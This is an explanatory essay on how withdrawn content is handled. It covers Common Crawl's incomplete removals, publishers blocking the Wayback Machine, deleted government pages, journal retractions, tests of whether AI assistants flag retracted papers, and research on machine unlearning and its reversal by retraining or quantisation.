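The New York Times asked Common Crawl to remove its content in July 2023, and that November a spokesman said the paper was pleased that Common Crawl had complied. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents Danish publishers, first wrote to Common Crawl in July 2024. That December, Common Crawl's lawyer told the alliance that about 50% of its members' content had been removed. Other publishers were told that removal was 50%, then 70%, then 80% complete.

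Alex Reisner of The Atlantic checked the files and found that many articles from the Times, the Danish publishers and others were still there. The Atlantic published his findings in November 2025, and the marketing news site PPC Land describes them in detail. The storage system logs when each file last changed, and none of the content files seemed to have changed since 2016. Yet a search for nytimes.com on Common Crawl's website returned "no captures" for every crawl from 2013 to 2022. Reisner found similar false results for more than 1,000 other domains, and at least one publisher had concluded from the search tool that its articles were gone.

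Common Crawl's executive director, Skrenta (2025), replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* and denied lying to publishers. He explained that Common Crawl can't edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity, so it leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and blocks access to them through its public search tools. He called this standard practice in large-scale web archiving and wrote that nobody at Common Crawl had ever claimed removal was instantaneous or complete.

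So the two sides seem to agree that the old articles are still in the files. The lawyer's 50% remains unexplained. Skrenta didn't tell Reisner where the percentages came from, and it is hard to see what half of the content could have been removed from if no content file had changed.

His comparison with other archives is only partly fair. Calgary also keeps what it withdraws, but the public can't read it. Common Crawl hid the articles from people who use its search page but left them in files that AI developers can download. A publisher who wanted to keep its work out of training data got almost the opposite of what it asked for. Similarly, people lost access to Bing's cached pages before Copilot did.

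In June 2026 a lawyer for Digital Content Next, a trade body for US publishers, sent Common Crawl a cease and desist letter. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, reports that the letter demanded that Common Crawl stop copying members' protected content and delete what it already had. According to the letter, Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed that it was complying, then said much later that the technical work would cost too much. If that's accurate, the files can be changed, but doing so is expensive. The lawyers are considering whether Common Crawl's statements amounted to misrepresentation. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter.

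Common Crawl publishes a registry of sites that have opted out, including the BBC, Reuters and more than 900 news sites that another trade body listed in a single entry. In their letter, the publishers object to having to opt out at all, arguing that copyright law doesn't require it. Even completely deleting an article from Common Crawl's archive now wouldn't remove it from the datasets already built from its files. Developers have built more than 50 such training datasets, and people have downloaded them tens of millions of times.

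### News sites against the Wayback Machine

Some publishers stop archives from copying their pages in the first place. In *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, Deck and Tameez (2026) counted 382 news sites that restricted the Archive in May, 141 more than in January. Of these sites, 342 were local and 93% were in the United States. According to Techdirt, many of the local sites belong to five large chains, so publishers may have made far fewer than 342 separate decisions.

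WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) gives a much smaller number, 23, but it counts only major news sites that block a particular crawler. The Guardian doesn't block the crawler, but it keeps its articles out of the Archive's API, the interface that lets programs request pages automatically, and filters them out of the Wayback Machine's ordinary pages. The New York Times goes further, using technical measures beyond robots.txt, according to EFF, a digital rights group.

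The publishers worry about AI scraping. Robert Hahn, who handles licensing at The Guardian, said that AI businesses want structured databases of content and that the Archive's API was an obvious place to find one. Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*, which quotes him, says he considered the Wayback Machine itself less risky. Nicholas Thompson, The Atlantic's chief executive, called the Wayback Machine an amazing resource but feared that everything on it would end up with AI companies large and small.

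The Archive considers itself collateral damage. It limits bulk downloads and watches for automated copying, and Graham calls the publishers' reasons for blocking it unfounded, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*. The Internet Archive's help page on the dispute quotes Andrew Deck, who found that no publisher he spoke to could name an AI company that had taken its articles through the Archive.

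That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if an AI company copied articles from the Wayback Machine, the requests would go to the Archive's servers and the publisher would never see them. The Archive is in a better position to know, but it has an interest in the answer. The harm from blocking the Archive is fairly clear, however. EFF notes that publishers edit and remove articles, sometimes without saying so, and that an archived page is often the only way to find out. Wikipedia alone links to more than 2.6 million archived news articles. A publisher that blocks the Archive makes its future corrections and deletions much harder to trace, whether or not it means to.

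### When a government deletes its own pages

The best argument against deferring to withdrawals is that governments also withdraw information, as the US government did with many federal pages in early 2025. Suppose a doctor asks an assistant what a federal health page recommended in December 2024. If the assistant withheld the answer because the government had taken the page down, it would help officials hide what the government had told the public. The usual reasons for deference hardly apply, since an agency has no personal privacy to protect and citizens need its past statements to judge what it says now.

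Archives had copies of many of these pages because they didn't wait for a sign of trouble before saving them. The End of Term Web Archive, a joint project, has saved federal websites around the end of presidential terms since 2008. The Internet Archive had also stopped consulting robots.txt on government sites eight years before these pages were taken down, so an agency couldn't hide its old pages just by editing that file. But about four in ten of the dead pages in Pew's sample had no archived copy, though the rate for government pages could be higher or lower.

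A developer could make an exception for governments, which would work well for addresses ending in .gov or .mil but would miss other sites run by people with political power. In 2013 the UK Conservative Party removed old material from its website, which used an ordinary .com address. The British Library had been archiving the site since 2004, according to a Guardian report quoted in a comment on CogDogBlog, but planned to let people read the copies only on terminals in its building. An assistant with an exception only for official government sites would have helped the party, even though its old promises mattered to voters.

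Officials can also cite privacy to get other people's work removed. Qurium (2025), which keeps copies of news sites, found that people had been requesting the removal of its copies for four years without its knowledge. In March 2025, a "Web Analysis Cell" in Pakistan requested the removal of Qurium's copy of a human rights page from the news site Fact Focus, citing defamation and personal information. The page may have contained personal details that deserved protection, but an assistant couldn't tell from the stated reason without looking at the page.

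Some government withdrawals do deserve respect. If an agency takes down a spreadsheet because it accidentally included patients' names, the assistant should leave out the names to protect the patients. If an agency replaces medical advice that turned out to be dangerous, the assistant can give the old advice with its date and tell the user that the agency has replaced it.

### Reading an archived copy

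An assistant that finds a page in an archive should first check when the archive saved it and who ran the site then. A later owner's robots.txt file isn't evidence of what the original author wanted. The assistant should also include the date the page was saved in its answer, as it would include the date of an old arrest report.

A copy that is still public is weak evidence that its author doesn't mind. Archives mostly wait for requests, and the woman who deleted her post may not know that a copy exists. The archive also gives her some protection, because a stranger would usually need her post's address to find it in the Wayback Machine. An assistant with access to the copy might reveal her diagnosis to someone who knows only her name. An assistant should therefore be more careful with personal pages than the archive that holds them.

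A newspaper that blocks AI crawlers hasn't taken back its reporting, so an assistant has no reason to hide a story's existence or its main facts from a user. But an assistant that fetched the full article from the Wayback Machine and reproduced it would be doing what the newspaper was trying to prevent. It would also give other publishers a good reason to block the archive.

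## How does science treat retracted papers, and do assistants follow?

Scientific journals usually leave a retracted paper online with a label. Under the notice view, assistants should treat withdrawn information in much the same way. In tests, assistants have often repeated retracted findings without any warning, although none of the systematic tests covers a model released after August 2025.

### Who retracts a paper, and why

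A journal's editor normally decides whether to retract a paper. Under *Scientific Misconduct*, guidance from the ICMJE, an international committee of medical journal editors, the authors should ideally write the retraction, but an editor can issue it alone if they won't. The editors of *Science* retracted the arsenic paper over most of its authors' objections, and the same happens with little-known papers. In a *Retraction Note* on a 2022 study of scans of a rare pancreatic tumour, the editor of BMC Medical Imaging wrote that the authors hadn't satisfactorily answered concerns about where some of the data came from. One author disagreed with the retraction and four didn't reply.

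Many journals follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), an advisory body that updated its retraction guidelines in 2025. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* sets out three responses to a problem. A journal corrects a small error that doesn't affect the conclusions. It retracts a paper if there is clear evidence of unreliable findings or of misconduct such as plagiarism, unethical research or compromised peer review. If the concerns are credible but the evidence is inconclusive, it publishes an "expression of concern". The new guidelines also cover paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent papers. Grounds for retraction now include authorship that nobody can verify and undisclosed use of AI, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*.

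COPE wants notices to appear as soon as possible but sets no deadline. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* found a median delay of more than two years between publication and retraction in that field. Misconduct accounted for 469 of the 582 retractions. Until the notice appears, even an assistant that checks every source will find no retraction.

Under ICMJE's rules, retracted papers stay public and are clearly labelled. This makes practical sense because other papers have usually cited the retracted one by then. If it were removed, its claims would remain in those papers, and a reader who followed the citation would find an error page with no explanation.

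NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), from a US standards body for libraries and publishers, explains how to label a retracted paper. The publisher puts "RETRACTED:" in front of the title. The colon distinguishes the label from an ordinary use of the word, as in a dental paper called "Retracted Teeth". The publisher also adds a watermark and the date, links the paper and the retraction notice to each other, and makes the notice free to read. Journals rarely remove a paper entirely. They reserve removal for cases such as a court order or a risk to someone's privacy, and even then they keep the title and the authors' names online.

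Researchers often ignore retractions. Bakker (2025) estimates in *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice* that only about 5% of citations to retracted papers acknowledge the retraction. The scientific literature that models learn from therefore repeats many retracted claims without mentioning the retraction, which may partly explain the test results.

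### When the finding may still hold

A retraction doesn't always mean the finding is wrong. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) name five main causes: plagiarism, duplicate publication, ethical violations, misconduct or fraud, and mistakes. Only the last two suggest that the findings lack support. The table also includes manipulated peer review and withdrawn preprints, and lists what an assistant might do in each case.

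| Reason | What it implies about the finding | What an assistant should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fabricated data or a serious error | The paper no longer supports it | Mention the retraction and look for other evidence |
| Plagiarism | It may hold | Mention the retraction and cite the original author |
| Duplicate publication | It is as strong as it was in the first version | Cite the first version |
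| Unethical research | It may hold | Mention the breach, if it uses the paper at all |
| Manipulated peer review | Nobody independent has properly checked it | Treat it as unreviewed |
| Authors withdrew a preprint | It depends on their reason | Say that the authors withdrew it, and give the reason if they stated one |

The reason for a retraction matters, as a case of plagiarism shows. *Post retraction citations in context* describes a 2007 paper on biomarkers in cancer research that contained whole sentences copied from an earlier article by Mayne. The journal retracted the paper within ten months, but researchers went on to cite it more than a hundred times. None of the papers that cited it in 2015 and 2016 also cited Mayne. An assistant that only warned users away from the 2007 paper might lead them to doubt a sound result, and would still leave Mayne without credit.

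Publishers sometimes retract a paper without establishing that its findings are wrong. In *Retracted* (2023), the publisher Hindawi withdrew a paper on detecting cancer from CT scans after finding systematic manipulation of peer review. Hindawi wrote that it couldn't vouch for the paper's reliability, and that the notice was meant only to alert readers to the compromised review. An assistant that reported this as "the method doesn't work" would be claiming more than Hindawi did.

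A preprint is a manuscript that its authors post before peer review. Withdrawing one is usually their own decision, so it needn't mean that an editor has investigated anything. They may have found an error, disagreed about who should be listed as an author, or changed their minds. The large preprint servers generally keep the earlier version readable alongside the withdrawal notice. Withdrawal by a journal can be more drastic. Under Elsevier's *Article Correction, Retraction and Removal Policy*, when the company withdraws an article it has posted online before final publication, it replaces the whole text with a withdrawal notice. An assistant therefore can't infer from the word "withdrawn" alone who objected to a paper or why.

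### Retraction databases

Retractions are much easier to look up than deleted posts. The blog Retraction Watch has collected them in a database for years, including many that publishers never reported to Crossref, which registers permanent identifiers (DOIs) for papers. Crossref acquired the database in September 2023 and made it public. According to Crossref's *Retraction Watch*, the blog's staff still update it every working day. Entries list the reasons for a retraction and distinguish retractions from corrections, expressions of concern and reinstatements.

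A program can download the whole list or query it through Crossref's API. AI agents can also use *retractionwatch-mcp* (2026), an open-source tool that checks a single DOI or a batch of them.

The Retraction Watch database isn't complete. Its co-founder Ivan Oransky told MIT Technology Review that a comprehensive one would take more resources than anyone has, because people have to do the work by hand. In *Retracted articles* (2026), a user of the reference manager Zotero complained that the software showed no warning for a paper its publisher had marked as retracted months earlier. The user suspected Zotero checked the Retraction Watch list but not the publishers' own reports to Crossref. An assistant can avoid that gap by checking both, since Crossref's API supplies them together.

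### Tests without web search

Thelwall and colleagues ran the largest of the early tests in September 2024. They chose 217 papers that had received a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted most of them, and the rest had corrections, expressions of concern or other serious criticism. They gave each paper's title and abstract to ChatGPT 4o-mini 30 times and asked it to rate the quality of the research. They used OpenAI's API, so the model had no web search.

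None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. On a British scale from one star to four, 73% of the papers averaged between three stars (internationally excellent) and four (world leading). The model's training data ended in October 2023, but this explains little, because only eight of the papers first drew serious criticism after that date.

The researchers never asked ChatGPT directly whether a paper had been retracted, "because that's not what a user would do", Thelwall says in Khedkar's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*. That makes the test realistic, but ChatGPT might have identified some of the retractions if asked.

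In a second test, researchers asked the model whether 61 claims from retracted papers were true, repeating each question ten times. About two-thirds of its answers were at least partly positive. It consistently endorsed a claim about the earliest known cheetah species that was based on a forged fossil and came from a paper retracted in 2012. It was more careful about some health claims. It doubted or denied five of the 61 claims every time, and three of those were about COVID-19.

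In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) later asked three open-weight models directly about retractions, giving them the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent papers that journals had retracted before October 2023. The models ran offline, so they couldn't look anything up. GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 of the retractions (18%), Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19 (12%).

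All three models recognised the same 14 papers, far more than expected by chance, so some retractions had left a usable trace in the weights. But they often gave the wrong reasons. Gemma correctly identified a retracted paper on superconductivity, then said there had been concerns about fabricated data. According to the journal's notice, the paper misdescribed the materials, measurements and data processing, and others had questioned the reliability of its electrical data. An assistant that gave Gemma's explanation would pass on an accusation of fraud that isn't in the notice.

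Both studies happened to include some papers labelled as retracted. In 2024, two of the abstracts submitted to ChatGPT turned out to be retraction notices, and the model rated those papers at barely more than one star. In the 2026 study, three papers in a comparison set had "RETRACTED:" in their titles, and models given the full text identified the retraction in eight of nine attempts. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that models can use a retraction notice when they are shown one. An assistant that reads the publisher's labelled page is therefore likely to do better than one that relies on its weights or an old copy.

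### Tests of chatbots and research tools

Results for consumer chatbots are more mixed. Weikuan Gu and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025), its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. A later paper by other researchers reports that the same study found unacknowledged retracted work in more than 70% of prompts. These accounts are hard to reconcile, so the study is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT failed. It's also unclear whether ChatGPT could search the web.

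In June 2025 MIT Technology Review asked four AI research tools, which retrieve documents to answer from, questions based on the same 21 papers. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit five, all without mentioning the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, including Retraction Watch, and in August it cited only five. This is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of adding retraction data, but it measured how many retracted papers the tool cited, and a tool can lower that number by leaving papers out without disclosing it.

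ChatGPT did better in a larger study. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, asked three assistants which study had reached the conclusion of each of 93 retracted stem cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and mentioned a retraction in about 47 of them, with the reason and a warning. Grok 3 used retracted papers in 69 answers and mentioned the retraction in 32. DeepSeek-V3 used only one, without a warning, but this doesn't show caution, since it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers. None of the assistants described any of 20 comparison papers as retracted.

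False warnings were much more common when Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers and asked which had been retracted. The list included 50 retracted and 50 valid papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a record number of retractions, and 32 by other people named J. Boldt. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers on average. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers and about 4.5% of the other authors' papers. The chatbots may have been judging papers partly by their author's reputation, which is unfair to Boldt's co-authors and even more unfair to people who share his name.

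The broadest comparison of consumer tools is *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research in May 2026. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested free versions of nine tools between June and September 2025, using the ten most cited retracted papers and five of the most recently retracted. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper. They also asked whether the paper had been retracted and why. They asked everything twice.

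| Tool | Papers with all five answers right (of 15) | Retracted papers in overviews or lists without a warning (of 15) | Questions where the rating changed on repetition (of 75) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |
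| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |

With only 15 papers, the difference between eight and six means very little. The three zeros are more striking because Consensus, ScienceOS and SciSpace are made for research, so access to documents evidently wasn't enough by itself. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of these tools rely on fixed databases that don't regularly take in new retractions, while ChatGPT 5 and Claude can draw on a wider range of sources. But the study couldn't establish whether a wrong answer came from a failed search or from poor reasoning about the results.

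In the middle column, a tool passed the overview and list questions if it left the retracted paper out, even if it had failed to find the paper. So Copilot's low figure there doesn't show that it warned anyone.

AI companies have since replaced many of the models in these studies. The newest, ChatGPT 5 and GPT OSS 120B, date from August 2025, and a current assistant that searches the web by default may do much better. The only recent evidence is anecdotal. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) describe asking ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended a paper by the food researcher Brian Wansink as the most directly relevant, without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in 2017. Their post appeared in October 2026, so the problem hasn't disappeared, but one answer can't show how common it is.

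### How often a "retracted" verdict is right

Thelwall's 2026 study also gave the three models 34,070 unretracted papers from eight journals. The models rarely called these papers retracted, but retracted papers are so rare that even a few false claims can outnumber the correct ones.

GPT OSS 120B, for example, recognised 18% of the retracted papers from their titles and abstracts. Thelwall reports each model's false claims only for the full-text test, in which GPT OSS made 40 and Gemma 15. For titles and abstracts, Thelwall gives only a combined figure of 28 false claims against 48,803 correct answers, or about 0.057%. The calculation below assumes that GPT OSS made false claims at this rate.

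Suppose that 1 paper in 1,000 is retracted and the model judges a million papers. It recognises 180 of the 1,000 retracted papers and wrongly flags about 573 of the other 999,000. The share of its "retracted" verdicts that are right is

180 ÷ (180 + 573) = 180 ÷ 753 ≈ 24%.

So about three in four of its verdicts would be wrong, and it would still miss 820 retracted papers. The share of correct verdicts, 24%, is sensitive to the borrowed error rate. It would fall to about 18% if GPT OSS had made all 28 false claims while judging all 34,070 papers, and rise to 100% if GPT OSS had made none.

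The assumption of 1 in 1,000 is reasonable but perhaps a little high. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) counted 1,657 retracted and 3,035,375 published articles for 2024 in Scopus, a large index of research. At that rate, about 1 in 1,800, the share of correct verdicts would fall to about 15%, though journals will probably retract more 2024 papers in time. The 18% recognition rate is also on the high side, because Thelwall chose famous retractions, which a model was most likely to have learned about.

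Suppose we add a lookup in a database that lists 95% of retractions, and the lookup wrongly flags one valid paper in 100,000 as retracted. Both figures are illustrative.

| Method | Retracted papers found | Retracted papers missed | Valid papers flagged | Share of verdicts that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model alone | 180 | 820 | 573 | 24% |
| A lookup only for papers the model flags | 171 | 829 | 0 | Nearly 100% |
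| A lookup for every paper | 950 | 50 | 10 | 99% |

Checking only the papers that the model flags as retracted would remove almost all the false warnings but find none of the retractions it missed. An assistant should therefore look up every paper it relies on, which takes little effort because an answer rarely cites more than a few dozen.

However, an assistant can only look up a paper if it knows which one to check. When ChatGPT endorsed the cheetah claim, it was answering a factual question that cited no source. An assistant would first have to search for the claim's source, and it may have no particular reason to if the claim seems like common knowledge.

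### Accuracy and the owner's wishes

Most failures in these tests are failures of accuracy. If an assistant reports a retracted drug trial without a warning, the user may form a false belief about the drug. The editor retracted the trial to prevent that belief, but didn't ask people to stop discussing the paper. An outdated hospital guideline can mislead a user in much the same way, even if nobody has withdrawn it.

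An assistant's score therefore doesn't show whether it respects owners' wishes. A developer could get nearly perfect results with a good database, but the same assistant might still tell a stranger about the illness in the woman's deleted post, which no database lists.

Giving notice can even go against an author's wishes. A researcher who invented data might prefer that everyone forget the paper, but the scientific norm is to give notice anyway because other people may still be relying on the result. An author who thinks the editor was wrong has a better complaint, which an assistant can respect by mentioning the disagreement, as in the notice about the pancreatic tumour study.

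Telling users that a paper has been retracted is better than leaving out every retracted paper. Labenbacher and colleagues think that research tools could reasonably exclude such papers by default, but that general assistants should often discuss them and state their status, since people may need them for historical or methodological reasons. Their test included Andrew Wakefield's 1998 study, which helped start the scare about vaccines and autism. A parent who asks an assistant about that study needs to know that the journal retracted it. Staying silent out of deference to the retraction would be a mistake, because it might leave the parent believing the study.

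The tests are more informative about whether assistants notice withdrawals. Retractions should be among the easiest to notice because, unlike a private person's deletion, they come with public notices, labelled titles and a free database. Yet the three offline models missed more than 80% of the famous ones.

Accuracy and an owner's wishes both matter when a journal removes a paper because it exposes a patient. NISO advises taking down the abstract and main text but keeping a public record that the paper existed. An assistant with an old copy could similarly tell a user that the journal removed the paper, while leaving out anything that might identify the patient.

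## Can a trained model be made to forget?

A developer can't delete a patient's details from a trained model the way a journal can edit them out of a paper, because no single group of weights holds those details and nothing else. The developer can train a new model without the paper, which removes its influence, or adjust the existing model until it stops repeating the details. Adjustment may only suppress the details, leaving them in the weights. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), Bogen, Cooper and colleagues argue that removal and suppression are different goals and that neither guarantees the other.

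### Exact unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in its training set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, set out the formal definition. Call the full training data D, the data to remove F (the forget set) and everything else R (the retain set). Training involves chance, for example in the order of the texts, so two runs on R produce slightly different models. Unlearning is exact if

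distribution of Unlearn(model trained on D, F) = distribution of Train(R)

The changed model must be indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without F. Even someone who could read every weight couldn't tell whether the developer had removed the woman's post or had never used it.

Retraining from scratch meets this definition, but it throws away all the computing that went into the old model, and thousands of people might ask for deletions at different times. A developer could collect the requests and retrain once, as Bogen and colleagues note, but the woman's post would stay in the model until the retraining.

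Splitting the training data lowers the cost. The best-known scheme, SISA, works roughly like this:

1. Divide the data into separate parts called shards, say 20 of equal size.
2. Train one component model on each shard, and combine the components' answers.
3. When someone asks for a deletion, retrain only the component whose shard contained the data.

One request then takes a twentieth of the computation of full retraining. Saving copies of each component during training reduces this further, since retraining can start from the last copy made before the component saw the withdrawn data. But the advantage shrinks with more requests. If 20 requests fall on shards at random, they affect 20 × (1 − 0.95²⁰) ≈ 12.8 shards on average, or 64% of the training. With 100 requests, nearly every shard needs retraining.

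Each component also learns from only a twentieth of the text, so it will probably be weaker than a single model trained on everything. The developer can't apply this design to a model that has already been trained. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, consider the design prohibitively expensive for large language models.

*Unlearning at Scale* tests another exact method, replaying the training. The developer records the order of the data and the settings at each step, and saves copies of the model along the way. To delete an item, the developer returns to a copy saved before it first appeared and repeats the later steps with it blanked out. In a test with 5% of the records deleted, all 2.8 billion of the replayed model's weights matched those from a separate reference run.

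That is good evidence that exact deletion is possible in a model of this size, but the experiment covered less than an hour of extra training on a finished model. The replay also took almost as long as the original run, 3,136 seconds compared with 3,183. If m deleted items are scattered at random through the training data, the earliest appears on average about 1/(m + 1) of the way through, so the developer has to repeat about m/(m + 1) of the training, which is half for one item and 95% for 20.

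### Approximate unlearning

Most research therefore aims for approximate unlearning, in which the changed model only has to be close to a retrained one. Yoon and colleagues write this as

distance(changed model, model trained on R) ≤ τ

where researchers choose both the measure of distance and the tolerance τ. The usual methods start from the finished model:

1. Choose a forget set, such as the woman's post and some questions about it, and a retain set of other text.
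2. Measure the model's loss on both. The loss on a text y after a prompt x is −log p(y | x), where p is the probability that the model gives the text. A low loss means that the model expected it.
3. Change the weights slightly to raise the loss on the forget set while holding it down on the retain set.
4. Repeat until the model stops producing the unwanted text, or until its other answers begin to suffer.

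The training program carries out the third step by minimising

forget term + λ × retain term

The retain term is usually either the ordinary loss on the retain set or a measure of how much the model's predictions on that set differ from the original model's. The number λ sets the weight of the retain term relative to forgetting.

For gradient ascent, the simplest method, the forget term is

average over F of log p(y | x)

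Gradient ascent minimizes the ordinary loss with its sign reversed, which makes the text to be forgotten less likely. Suppose the model gives the woman's diagnosis a probability of 0.8 after her name, which is a loss of 0.22. Lowering the probability to 0.01 raises the loss to 4.6, and lowering it to 0.0001 raises it to 9.2. The loss has no upper limit, so gradient ascent keeps changing the model long after it has stopped naming the illness. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) note in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* that this quickly ruins the model's answers in general.

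Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, eases off as it succeeds. Its forget term is

−(2/β) × average over F of log σ(−β × log(p(y | x) ÷ p₀(y | x)))

Here p₀ is the original model's probability for the same text, so p ÷ p₀ is the fraction of that probability that remains. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how soon the push weakens. At the start, the fraction is 1 and NPO pushes as hard as gradient ascent. With β = 1, the push drops to about 18% of its starting strength when the fraction reaches 0.1, and to about 2% when it reaches 0.01. NPO therefore does less damage to the rest of the model, but *FIT to Forget* warns that it may also erase less.

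### Forgetting that brief retraining reverses

A model that no longer produces a text may still have most of what it learned from that text. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* by making models forget research abstracts and computer code, then training them again briefly. Before unlearning, a 6-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 78.9% on the texts to forget and 65.5% on other texts.

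| Unlearning method | Forgotten texts, after unlearning | Other texts, after unlearning | Forgotten texts, after retraining | Other texts, after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term, one request | 71.0% | 58.5% | About 77% | About 65% |
| Gradient ascent, 100 requests, small steps | 9.1% | 6.2% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| Gradient ascent, 100 requests, large steps | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
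| Gradient ascent with a retain term, changing only influential weights, 50 requests | 27.8% | 51.4% | 31.5% | 53.5% |

Some recovery is unsurprising in the first three tests, because the model was retrained on the forgotten texts themselves. But with 100 requests and small steps, accuracy also rose on texts left out of the retraining, from 6.2% to 65.0%. The model can hardly have learned all that from brief retraining on different texts, so most of the knowledge must have been there throughout. With large steps the forgetting lasted, but only because the model had stopped working.

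Xu, Yue and colleagues call the last result "seemingly irreversible", and it is the closest to what a person asking for deletion would want. But the test was easier, because the retraining used unrelated text, and the forgetting also lowered accuracy by 14 points on material the model was supposed to keep. In their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forgotten texts was enough to restore performance.

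A study listed by MATS, an AI safety research programme, had a similar finding about facts that models had learned in their original training. Further training on some of the facts brought accuracy back to 88% of its level before unlearning. The study also suggests that testing unlearning on facts researchers have only just taught the model makes it look more durable than it is. Many tests use such facts, about invented people such as authors, because researchers can then compare the result cleanly with a model that was never trained on the facts. The woman's post, by contrast, would have entered the model during its original training.

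### Forgetting that compression reverses

Forgotten material can also return without any retraining. To save memory, developers often store a finished model's weights at lower precision, which is called quantisation. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight to one of them. Unlearning usually changes each weight very little, to protect the rest of the model, so rounding can erase the change.

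*QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) measured this in a 7-billion-parameter model. Unlearning had moved the weights by about 0.00003 on average, while neighbouring values in the paper's simple 4-bit scheme were about 0.27 apart, so more than 99.9% of the weights rounded to the same value as before unlearning. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) used a finer 4-bit format that is common in practice, but the changes were still 47 to 828 times too small to alter the rounded values.

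*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reported the problem. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) confirmed it on a standard test in which models have to forget BBC News articles.

| Source | What the model had to forget | What came back at 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* | Material in an introductory example | Retained knowledge returned to about 89% |
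| Mishra and Mehreen | Mainly news articles, 7-billion-parameter model | Up to 80% or more of the forgotten knowledge |
| Wang and colleagues | News articles, 7-billion-parameter model, average of several methods | Knowledge rose from about 13% of the original model's to about 54% |
| Sadhu and colleagues | Answers to multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, 8-billion-parameter model | Accuracy rose by about 5 to 7 percentage points |

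These figures measure different things, so they can't be ranked against each other. Some of the methods whose effects survived compression had little effect to begin with. Across 94 experiments, Sadhu and colleagues found that the gentler methods, including NPO, lowered accuracy on the questions the model was meant to forget by only 1.6 points on average.

A company that runs its own assistant can deal with much of this by testing the compressed model before releasing it. The developer of an open-weight model has less control, because anyone who downloads the model can compress it or train it further.

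### Is it enough that the model doesn't answer?

Yoon and colleagues think researchers overuse the word "unlearning". They would keep it for methods that aim to match a model retrained without specified data. They would use other names for training a model to refuse, replacing one fact with another, or filtering a model's answers. By their definition, gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO) are usually suppression, because they make certain outputs less likely without guaranteeing a match with a retrained model.

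The distinction affects how people read test results. Many tests count a model as successful if it fails to give the forgotten answer, so a model that refuses every question about the woman would get a perfect score. A model retrained without her post might still answer some of them correctly, from other sources or by a lucky guess, and would score worse even though it never trained on the post. Yoon and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare an unlearned model with a retrained one, or with the best available substitute, and to check whether the forgotten material returns.

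They also consider the objection that people mainly care whether a model discloses their information. They accept that preventing disclosure is often enough, but not when someone needs the data's influence removed or the forgetting has to survive later changes to the model. The woman's main worry is probably that a stranger will learn her diagnosis, so reliable suppression would give her most of what she wants. But a novelist who objects to a company profiting from her books wouldn't be satisfied by a model that had learned her style and refused to quote her.

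### Methods built to last

Several teams have tried to make forgetting survive compression, which rounds a model's weights. Sadhu and colleagues look for the parts of the network that produce the unwanted answers and change only those, about 3% of the weights. They avoid the changes that would most affect other knowledge, then enlarge any change too small to survive rounding. In their main test, compression lowered accuracy on the forgotten questions by a further 4 points instead of raising it, and the model's score on a general knowledge test stayed within 3 points of the original.

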